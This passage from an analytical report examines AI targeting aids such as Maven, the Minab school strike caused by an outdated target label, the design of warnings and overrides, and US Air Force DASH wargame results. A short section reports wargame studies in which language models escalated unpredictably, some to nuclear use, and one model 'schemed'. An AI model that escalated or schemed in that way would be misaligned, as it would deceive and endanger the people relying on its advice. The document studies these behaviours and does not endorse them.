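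A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, all under the same rules. But the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. One exception was a 2024 attack in Iraq. Afterward, Central Command's technology chief said Maven had helped identify the targets. The military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

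Shabibi concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. That counts against confident claims that AI made targeting more humane, but it is not evidence that Maven increased harm.

He also describes a case from Syria that illustrates what an approval step has to add. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in identifying who was inside.

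### How faster targeting could spare civilians

People also make deadly targeting mistakes without AI. Crootof lists a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that hit misidentified people and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. To judge an aid fairly, we should compare it with this record rather than with a perfect reviewer.

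Better information could prevent some of these mistakes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), by the American research organisation CNA, draws on a review of thousands of incidents over about 15 years to identify problems that AI might solve. In one incident, a pilot wrongly connected information about a threat with a place where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked it. Software that compared the pilot's aim point with the reported location could have warned of the mismatch. An aid could also flag a school on a map, or detect that people had entered a building since the last image. Speed helps here because the warning has to arrive before the strike.

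A faster aid can also let a force wait until a strike would endanger fewer civilians. Planners who need only ten minutes to prepare an attack on a launcher can hold off until it leaves a residential street, while planners who need a day may strike it wherever it is when they finish. Palantir claims more broadly that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but that can't be tested with the published strike data.

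These benefits depend on what a force does with the time it saves. If planning a strike now takes seconds of labour instead of four hours, as Palantir's figures imply, a force could add a 20-minute independent review to every target and still save more than 90 percent of the labour. It could also use all the saved time to strike more targets, in which case civilians would benefit only where the aid itself had become more accurate.

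## Keeping target data current and making warnings count

A careful reviewer can still approve a strike on a school if the target record describes what the building used to be. This seems to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, when missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. An analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, and software reportedly warned that the intelligence was old, but the strike went ahead.

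### How a school stayed on a target list

The building used to be part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, and someone painted the walls blue and pink and marked out a sports field on the asphalt. Officials said the building had not always been a school, and it is not clear when the school opened. But the school had been online for years, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

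In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

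That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, had long given Iran's navy less attention than China, North Korea or Iran's missiles. When President Trump made the navy one of the war's top targets, planners probably had to rely on some of the agency's least maintained records.

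The agency's entry still coded the school as a military target when it reached Central Command, and officers there used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old entries against newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional step called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began vetting before the strikes on Iran.

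The outdated label may have been a bigger problem than the age of the imagery. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had been up for at least three years by then, and Airwars (2026) cites a Reuters finding that the coloured walls were visible from space as early as 2018. If these dates are right, even the old imagery showed signs of a school, and the label was older than the imagery.

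Three sources told CNN, in a report from July, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had also repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays their claim that senior officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the records before the war started. The New Arab does not name the platform, so it is unclear whether it was Maven.

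An injured teacher said the first missile hit at about 11:16 a.m. and a second less than a minute later. The school was already closing because of the war. Many parents said it had told them of the closure no more than half an hour before the strike, and many had not yet arrived.

### How many people died

All the counts agree that most of the dead were children, but the totals differ.

| Who gives the figure | Killed | Children among them |
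|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian state media | 168 | Most |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, April | 156 | 120 students |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October | 157–168 | 123–125 |

The early figures were probably too high. Many bodies were hard to identify, and after an investigation that used DNA tests, the prosecutor corrected the earlier figure of 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars identified all 157 people in its minimum count by name. The UN figures come from Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The Times of Israel's *US may have struck Iranian girls’ school after using outdated data* cites an Iranian ambassador who said 150 students died. The New Arab cites state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 teachers, although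 other outlets treat 168 as the total.

### Was the aid at fault?

The first reports mostly did not blame the software. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing programs had caused the error, and that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's sources blamed the people who had built the target list over the years. They said a reviewer who noticed an anomaly would normally have asked for a computer-vision check, which compares old and new images pixel by pixel, but a reviewer without a current picture had little reason to ask.

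By September, officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation had given Bloomberg a different account. They said the investigation had found a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Chennamkulath summarises their account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

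These statements are compatible because people made the wrong entry and failed to correct it, but an aid that never chooses a target can still affect how quickly a wrong entry becomes an approved strike. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people judge targets.

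The phrase "heavy reliance on AI" could mean two things. Officers may have accepted a target because the software presented it as sound, which would be automation bias and a reason to change the display. Or the command may have planned more strikes than its staff could check because the software could process them, which would be a reason to limit the target list. The officials' summary does not distinguish between the two, though the investigation presumably does.

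CNN's account doesn't fit automation bias well. If it is right, the software passed on a wrong label identifying the site as military but also correctly warned that the site should be checked again, and the officers acted on the label. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit well either, since the sources said the officials were saving time, not that they distrusted the software.

The same kind of error has happened without AI. In 1999 the CIA, working from old maps, gave the military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" but had suffered because staff were spread thin. The similarity to Minab is good evidence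 that the error there could have happened without AI. AI could still have made a difference, because a command that plans strikes faster has less time to discover a bad record before using it.

Semafor also suggests that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it can take in more information than human-led systems and a simple internet search might have found the school. Later reporting weakens the case for AI as a remedy. At least one analyst had already found the change, and a source told CNN that a surveillance tool had also detected it, though the two reports may describe the same episode. Another detection might have had no more effect than the analyst's note, because nothing linked noticing the change to altering the strike list.

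### The inquiries

Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. A preliminary assessment found the United States at fault within two weeks, and a formal investigation was then to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike (Michigan Public, 2026). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" and that the investigation was nearly finished. Members of Congress demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not published them in late September. In December, Iran's state broadcaster reported a lawsuit over the strike (Press TV, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026).

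A fact-finding mission of independent experts set up by the UN Human Rights Council published a report concluding that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby base caused the damage. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

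The mission's finding about the point of impact fits the outdated-data explanation. The missile went where the planners had aimed it, and they were wrong about what was there. The legal conclusion is harder to assess from outside. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that intent, knowledge and foreseeability are very difficult to establish for such crimes, and that a key practical question is whether the attacker took feasible precautions. If officers did bypass a warning that told them to recheck the intelligence, the warning would be evidence that they had been told a precaution was needed, but not that they had time to take it.

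### What changed in Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has added open-source intelligence, such as public information about civilian activity near a target, and strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. By November, Palantir was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

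These changes address a weakness. Checking public maps could have revealed the school, which was in a local business listing, and a fresh review could have caught a label that earlier reviewers had wrongly approved.

But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst using Maven finds that a barracks has become a clinic, someone else has to change the official entry. Until they do, anyone who takes the target from the database without using Maven will get the old label. The Maven office could reduce this risk by sending every confirmed discrepancy to the agency that owns the record, with a deadline for correcting it, and by publishing a list of outstanding corrections to all users.

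Open-source data also has gaps. The Minab school had a website, but a village clinic may not, and a government at war may cut off the internet or post false listings to protect a headquarters. A public listing for a school is a good reason to stop and look, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that a building is military. An analyst who sees "no inconsistencies found" may think the evidence is stronger than it is, so the display should state what the software searched and how recent the newest image was.

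The changes also produce more warnings, but according to CNN, the problem in February was that officials bypassed the existing ones. Whether the new warnings will work better depends on how specific they are, how many there are, and what happens when someone tries to ignore them.

### Show how old the evidence is

A record can have separate dates for the newest evidence supporting its label, the newest image on file and the last review, and these are easy to confuse. A review that only confirms what is already in the file makes the record look more current without adding evidence. An aid that displayed only the latest review date could have made the Minab entry seem more reliable after each review that missed the school.

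With the facts now reported, a target display for the building might have looked like this:

- Label: IRGC naval facility, from the Defense Intelligence Agency
- Newest image that supports the label: 2013, when the building and the base shared a compound
- Newest image on file: 2019
- Evidence against the label: a dividing fence, three public entrances and a painted sports field
- Analyst's note, 2019: the site has changed; nobody has replied
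- Image from the past month: none

An officer could read this warning in a few seconds. It is much harder to dismiss than a general message that intelligence is out of date, because it gives a reason to doubt the data on this particular building.

A target label's origin matters as much as its age. The aid should trace each label to the observation behind it and count three copies of a MIDB label as one piece of evidence. Otherwise, officers may mistake a repeated error for confirmation, as the Patriot crews did in 2003.

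The age of a label can also help staff decide what to check first. If 1 percent of sites changed their use each year, the share of labels still correct after *t* years would be 0.99 to the power *t*. Of 1,000 labels, about 10 would be wrong after one year, 49 after five and 96 after ten. Most of those changes would be harmless, such as a depot that becomes a barracks, but a staff that can check only a few hundred records before a campaign should start with the oldest. According to The Decoder's article, some target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Real rates of change differ by type of site. A runway is likely to remain a runway for decades, while an ordinary building beside a base can change hands in a month, so the building's label should have a shorter age limit.

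### Carry dissenting notes with the target

The 2019 note was useful but stored in the wrong place. The thorough solution is to connect all the intelligence tools to the target database, but the delays to MARS suggest that this will take years. A simpler measure is to match records by location. When a target is added to a strike list, software could search for notes about anything within, say, 200 metres in every tool it has permission to read, and attach them to the target. Some would be irrelevant notes about neighbouring buildings, but an analyst could remove these.

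A note that contradicts a target's label should stay attached until someone answers it with evidence newer than the note. Otherwise the next reviewer can close it by repeating the old label. The analyst who wrote the note should also be told whether the correction went through, so they know whether to send it again.

Giving notes this much weight could let a single mistaken analyst hold up a lawful target, and a database with thousands of unanswered notes would need people to answer them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. A force with few analysts could require answers only for notes that dispute whether a site is military, and only once the site is on a current strike list. That would leave many errors in the database,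 but analysts would spend their time on the ones that could soon kill someone.

### Make an override cost a reason and a name

People must sometimes be able to override a warning. If a drone is watching a mobile launcher prepare to fire, nobody should wait for a database update, even though the launcher's record may be out of date in several ways. Commanders may also want to hit a building that has stood in the same place for years in the first hours, before the people and equipment inside leave, and that was probably part of the case for speed on 28 February. But waiting for a new satellite image of a building risks much less than waiting for one of a launcher, so the aid should make it harder to override a warning about a fixed site.

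The most important setting is what the system does with a target when nobody answers a warning about it. If the target stays on the list, a busy staff will strike it by default. Suspending the target until someone clears it means the staff will strike something else first, which is better for fixed sites as long as there are other verified targets to work on.

An officer should have to enter a name and a reason to clear the warning without a new check. This forcing step would take little time. If 300 of 1,000 targets had old records, writing reasons for all of them at two minutes each would take 10 person-hours. Rechecking them at 20 minutes each would take 100 person-hours, or 13 people working an eight-hour shift. These figures are invented, but they show that a large military has enough staff to do the rechecks and that an override will always be quicker. The aid should therefore make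 the check as easy as possible, for example by requesting a new image as soon as the target is proposed and placing it beside the old one.

The override log should name whoever made the decision. CNN's sources said that senior officials bypassed the warnings. If a junior officer has to enter 300 overrides to carry out such an order, the log will wrongly attribute the decisions to that officer. An order to skip a whole class of checks should therefore require a signature from whoever gives it and state how many targets it affects. A commander who has to sign for "300 sites not verified in the past five years" can't treat the choice as a technical detail.

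Written reasons can become a formality too, so the form should ask for something another person can check, such as which recent image the officer looked at. Someone outside the unit should read a sample of the overrides each week and compare them with what the strikes hit.

Investigators, and possibly prosecutors, can use a log of bypassed warnings, so a command may prefer an aid that warns less. Officers who fear blame may also refuse sound targets, which could leave a real threat in place. A force can reduce both problems by having people outside the command set the warning rules, and by accepting a well-founded override even when it turns out badly.

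### Keep warnings rare enough to read

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to stop responding to alarms when most of them don't matter. The term is common in hospitals, where monitors can sound so often that staff learn to ignore them. Alarm fatigue resembles the complacency people develop when an aid is rarely wrong.

A warning that depends only on a record's age would appear on a large share of targets in a database as old as MIDB, and officials who saw it so often might find it easier to bypass. Nobody has shown that such alarm fatigue played a part in Minab. CNN's sources spoke of expediency, which suggests a deliberate choice.

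The comparison below uses invented numbers for a list of 1,000 targets, 10 of which have become civilian sites.

| | Warn about every record over five years old | Warn when a new image contradicts the label |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 600 | 40 |
| Civilian sites among them | 9 | 8 |
| Warnings that reveal a civilian site | 1.5% | 20% |
| Warnings that officers investigate | 10% | 90% |
| Civilian sites caught, on average | 0.9 | 7.2 |

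The age rule looks better in a test of the software alone, because it flags nine of the ten civilian sites instead of eight, but busy officers using it would catch only about one. To catch as many as they would with the other rule, they would have to investigate 80 percent of the age rule's warnings, which means checking 480 targets instead of 36. The shares of warnings that officers investigate are guesses, and a buyer would have to measure them, but the example shows why developers should not choose a warning rule by its sensitivity alone.

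A record's age can still prompt the software to order a new image and compare it with the last one. The software then needs to alert a person only if it finds a contradiction. If cloud or a shortage of satellites prevents a new image, the target can stay suspended without an alarm. The comparison will also miss some changes, such as a school opening inside a barracks without any alteration to the outside, so staff should check a random sample of the sites that produced no warning.

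The warning should be quick to verify, as the routes drawn on the large mazes were in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments. Two dated images side by side, with the new fence and entrances marked, would let an officer judge the contradiction almost at once. A message such as "source data may be outdated" leaves the officer to find the images, and few people will do that on the first day of a war.

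Warnings also need maintenance. For each type, the office that runs the aid can count how often officers investigated it, how often they found a real problem, and how often they overrode it. The office should narrow or remove any type that almost never reveals a real problem. If officers usually override a warning that is usually right, the fault lies with the deadline or the orders, and rewording the message will not help.

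## Trying aids in exercises and wargames

An exercise lets a force watch officers use an aid before lives depend on it. The US Air Force has published results from its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) exercises in Las Vegas. The participants are mainly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. They first work through a simulated battle with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then have about two weeks to write an aid, which the battle managers try in similar scenarios (DefenseScoop, *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, 2025). The tasks come from an Air Force model that splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management (DefenseScoop, *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, 2025).

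### Five rounds in Las Vegas

| Round | Decision | Published result on speed | Published result on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Which actions are possible and allowed, from attack to resupply | Decisions seven times faster | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use on a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with people |
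| DASH 3, September 2025 | The full course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three decisions in sequence | One crew did five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Which action to take, and the course of action | No figure | No figure |

Four companies and a military software team built the aids for the first round, and US and Canadian battle managers tried them. The official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that the aids generated three times as many valid solutions as people alone. If "on par" refers to the rate of errors, the aids also generated about three times as many wrong solutions, which someone had to separate from the valid ones. Battle managers always worked without the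 aid first, so practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain in speed, though hardly all of it. The Navy's test of its TADMUS display avoided this problem by balancing the order.

In DASH 2, six companies and a military team built aids that ranked the available weapons for each target and often gave reasons. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that crews tried them in 45-minute runs. One airman said matching a weapon to a target took about ten minutes in the baseline run. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer spending ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to read one vendor's solutions.

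The ranking therefore determines what the officer sees. About 70 percent of one vendor's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force says a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of 300 solutions are unusable. These do much more harm at the top of the list than at the bottom, so a buyer should ask how often the first few options were valid.

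Reports of the aids' speed also differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the Air Force team behind the experiments, said the aids made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Another official said they took about eight seconds to produce ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. That would make the aids about 120 times faster per batch and 400 times faster per plan. None of these figures includes the time an officer needs to reach a sound decision.

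### The infrared weapon and the cloud

The second official, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, told reporters that the aids' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud. The headline's "hallucinations" describes this mistake loosely, because the software overlooked a constraint rather than inventing a weapon. A likely reason comes from the commander of the squadron that hosts DASH, who told DefenseScoop that some of the experiments produced wrong decisions because the Air Force hadn't supplied any weather data, which a human planner would have considered without being told.

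This is compatible with the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, since people make mistakes too. But the software's mistakes may be different. A battle manager who checks a plan for the errors that colleagues make might not check whether the software accounted for the weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors take more expertise to catch than blatant ones. To catch this one, an officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there. A display could show both facts beside the recommendation.

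General Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in "all the checks and balances". He expected later versions to improve, and wanted people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

### Why 97 percent against 48 is hard to interpret

In DASH 3, a course of action had to specify more than a weapon. One for a bomber, for example, also needed a route, refuelling, jamming and support against air defences. Six companies and a military team built the aids, and operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports the widely quoted result that 97 percent of the best software's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the plans people made.

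Henley doesn't say who in the Air Force graded the plans or whether the graders knew which plans came from software. She also doesn't give the number of plans, so the best score could mean 32 out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000.

The comparison is between the best of seven tools and what seems to be the human average. Chance alone would raise the top tool's score. If 85 percent of each tool's plans were valid in the long run, and graders looked at 20 plans from each, the highest score would be about 95 percent on average. A fairer report would give the scores of all seven tools and all the human teams.

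The winning developers probably owed their result partly to unusually good data preparation, not just luck. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that people and software received the same 20 or so pages of guidance and weapons data, and that this company had cleaned every spreadsheet and translated all the text for its software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also reports how hard the test was for the people, who had an hour to solve problems from outside their normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The organisers deliberately put them under stress. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

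In the software's favour, war also brings unfamiliar problems and too much to read. People in the experiment forgot or misremembered some of what they had read, while, as Ohlund put it, "the computer does not forget", which is an advantage in a headquarters. But the 48 percent figure comes from these people doing these tasks, and a team of specialists on a familiar task would presumably do better.

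DASH 3 also mostly lacked the weather that had exposed the software's weakness in DASH 2. The simulation couldn't fully model it, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't show that developers had solved the problem of the infrared weapon and the cloud. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The official accounts of DASH don't report how often officers spotted a bad plan. The Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, so it may have this figure. Without the error-catch and false-override rates, nobody can use the joint-accuracy formula to calculate how accurate officers and software were together. The software's high scores make these rates more important. If people could produce a viable plan only half the time in this scenario, they may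 also have been poor at recognising the three in a hundred plans from the best tool that were bad.

Henley reports that operators' trust grew during the experiment. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who had been sceptical, said that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Her description sounds like calibrated trust, because she also noticed what was missing. A rise in trust across the group is harder to interpret, since it could mean that people had learned when the tools were right or that they had stopped looking for errors.

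### Joining the tools together

In May 2026 the Air Force chained three aids in an experiment called MASH, the "multi-decision" version of DASH. The first recommended actions, the second matched weapons to them, and the third built the course of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) explains that different companies supplied the three aids in each simulation, and that laboratory software passed data between them. Errors can accumulate when aids are chained this way. If each aid is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right on only 73 percent of problems. If each is right 97 percent of the time, all three are right on 91 percent. Officers can reduce these errors by checking each aid's output before the next aid uses it, but the checks use up some of the time saved.

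The best-known result from MASH is one captain's estimate that his team, which had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier, completed five or six in that time with the software. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley describes the operators as "expert evaluators" whose job was to find the aids' limitations, with the developers sitting behind them. This is a good way to improve software but a poor way to learn how well officers will check it in war, because people ordered to find faults will look harder for them than people ordered to produce plans.

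Another DASH round followed in July 2026. Its task was to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026). A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement could change during the simulation. Henley writes that software compared each trial with the baseline in real time, so that vendors and operators could see what an aid had changed, but she reports no accuracy figures.

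Ohlund wants future rounds to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. These would bring the experiments closer to a commander's work but make them harder to score. Graders can agree that a bomber lacks the fuel for its route but may disagree about whether to risk the bomber. The organisers will therefore need several independent graders and should publish how often those graders disagreed.

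### How a generated plan can narrow a staff's thinking

*Anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, can lead a staff to choose a plan that is valid but wrong for the situation. Suppose a language model proposes crossing a river at the northern bridge. The staff works out how many engineers the crossing needs, moves the start to before dawn and adds a smoke screen. The officers have rewritten half the plan and improved it with every change, but nobody has asked whether to cross the river at all.

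Nguyen praised the software in DASH 3 for giving her team "a solid starting point to build from". Completing an 80 percent solution is a sensible way to save time on a routine strike. It is riskier when a team has yet to make the main choice, because people can fix a draft without thinking of an alternative.

Fluent text adds to the problem because a draft with timings, phases and unit names looks already thought through. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on them even when they knew the model was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". The article also describes a Princeton paper, which found that a popular chatbot's default replies worked like confirming evidence, "increasing confidence but bringing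 them no closer to the truth". The anchor can therefore be the planner's own idea, since an officer who asks for the best way to use the northern bridge will probably get a well-written plan for using it.

Asking for many plans helps only if they differ in what could make them fail. Suppose an aid writes ten plans that all depend on the same bridge, and there is a 20 percent chance that the enemy has destroyed it. The chance that all ten fail is at least 20 percent. Now suppose three officers write one plan each, each with a 30 percent chance of failing, for unrelated reasons. Each of their plans is worse than the aid's, but the chance that all three fail is only 2.7 percent. A count of options, such as the 6,000 in DASH 2, doesn't measure how many different ideas they contain.

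These studies of chatbot users did not test military planning, and the evidence from staffs is mixed. Experienced naval officers in the early TADMUS simulations had no AI to anchor them, yet they kept their first assessment of a threat whatever they learned later. Software might even reduce such anchoring. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's decision model, expects a rich set of machine-made options to counterbalance human biases. A sergeant in DASH 2, for example, said he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft when he needs to investigate something, but a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger. An aid can widen a staff's thinking if it includes equipment that the staff doesn't know about.

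A simulated crisis over Taiwan also suggests that machine advice isn't always narrow. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared a human council with an AI council. The AI council produced long lists that covered almost every angle, including evacuation, humanitarian aid and public communications. The human council concentrated on the issues it thought most pressing and made large decisions about those. A busy staff could use the AI's list to check for gaps, but would still have to decide what mattered most. The game compared the two councils' output, so it doesn't show how people's choices change after they read the AI's list.

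The US Army's staff college has tried language models in the step where a staff plays out its own plan against the enemy's likely reactions. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) presents the experiment as a way to add speed, depth and rigour, and as a model for the rest of the Army. A college could also use such exercises to test for anchoring. It would randomly assign half the staffs to see a generated plan first, and the other half to sketch two approaches of their own before seeing it. Instructors who didn't know which group each staff was in could then count the different approaches it had considered and the assumptions it had questioned.

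Until someone runs that test, the second procedure seems safer when time allows. A staff can also ask the software for plans that differ in a specified way, such as one that doesn't use the bridge and one that doesn't cross the river.

### When language models play the leaders

In many AI wargames, language models play national leaders. These games measure how the models behave. They are relevant to an officer's judgement only indirectly, because they show what kind of advice a similar model might give.

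In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared models with more than a hundred national-security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China with 21 possible actions. Models and experts agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model. The number and aggressiveness of the models' actions also changed depending on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between players or only state the team's choice. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models couldn't reproduce the effects of a player's background. Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but the set-up can still change the result.

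*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which eight simulated nations responded to one another over 14 days by choosing from 27 actions. All five language models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, in some cases nuclear. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends this kind of game from escalation to the legal and moral risks of the models' decisions.

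Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put newer models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. Payne found that Claude managed escalation much as sophisticated human leaders do, that GPT was optimistic in a way that resembled human wishful thinking, and that Gemini schemed. He thinks such games can help researchers study how crises develop, and adds that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

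Critics doubt how much can be learned about people from these results. One article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games between models offer little insight into a nuclear conflict that humans control. Another article in the same publication describes three games that differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The models had no specified goals, and they could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Each game was run only a few times, too few to show which change had mattered. The article calls for a research programme to calibrate AI players and the games. A headquarters that gets alarming or reassuring advice from a model has the same problem, since different instructions might have produced different advice.

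### When people play with or against AI

Games with human players are more relevant to the question of judgement, but it matters whether the AI advises the players or opposes them. In November 2025, NATO defence attachés played against an AI adversary in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) states that the aim was to find out whether an off-the-shelf system could imitate a state credibly, not to evaluate the attachés' decisions. A believable opponent is useful for training, but nobody in this game had to decide whether to take the AI's advice.

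The same month, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held a game called Frontlines of Rasputitsa to see whether people and AI could work as a team in wargaming. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the organisers introduced AI into every part of the game at once. A trial like that can reveal a wide range of difficulties, but makes it hard to tell which uses of AI helped the players and which hindered them.

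CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* studied a different influence on players, the knowledge that a rival has AI. It concluded that the balance of AI capabilities between rival states is unlikely to change how risky escalation seems, though it will change how states choose their responses. A player could respond sensibly to a rival's AI and still accept bad advice from their own aid.

The DASH rounds are therefore the most relevant of these games, because serving battle managers received advice and had to act on it. But the organisers have not reported the most important result, whether the advice made the final decisions better. They already record a baseline and grade plans, so they could fill much of this gap with little extra work by grading three sets of plans separately: those the battle managers made alone, those the software proposed, and those the battle managers chose after seeing the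 software's proposals. If the chosen plans scored lower than the software's proposals, the battle managers would be making the plans worse. If the two sets scored the same, the battle managers might be approving everything.

### What a game can show about war

Games are a good way to compare designs. Two groups can face the same simulated battle with different displays, and the organisers know what every contact really is, which a targeting cell in a real war may never learn. The organisers can also stop the game and ask the players what they believe. Games also reveal practical failures early. For example, in DASH 2 the aids failed to recognise some messages.

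The absolute figures carry over less well to war, where the enemy tries to deceive the software and adapts when something works. Developers in DASH wrote their aids after watching a scenario much like the one in the test. The players also know that nobody will die, and two weeks with an aid is too short for complacency to set in. A result such as 97 percent shows what the software achieved with clean data in one scenario, and a commander should expect less when the data is late or false.

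AI will make it possible to run more wargames, and a senior Air Force official said on 30 November that it will transform them (Losey, 2026, *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*). Thousands of simulated battles would help find weaknesses in the software, but they would show how officers respond to those weaknesses only if officers were playing.

Rare errors are difficult to study even when officers use the aid in an exercise. If an aid makes a serious mistake in one plan out of a hundred, a crew that accepts one plan for each of 20 problems has an 82 percent chance of never encountering one. The crew could finish with a perfect record without having practised catching such a mistake. Testers therefore have to insert mistakes deliberately to see how officers respond.

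## Testing whether people catch the aid's errors before fielding

A *seeded error* is a mistake that testers place in an aid's output to see whether operators catch it. Because the testers know where the mistakes are, they can count how many the operators miss, which is rarely possible after a real strike. But a badly designed test can make operators look much more vigilant than they will be in service.

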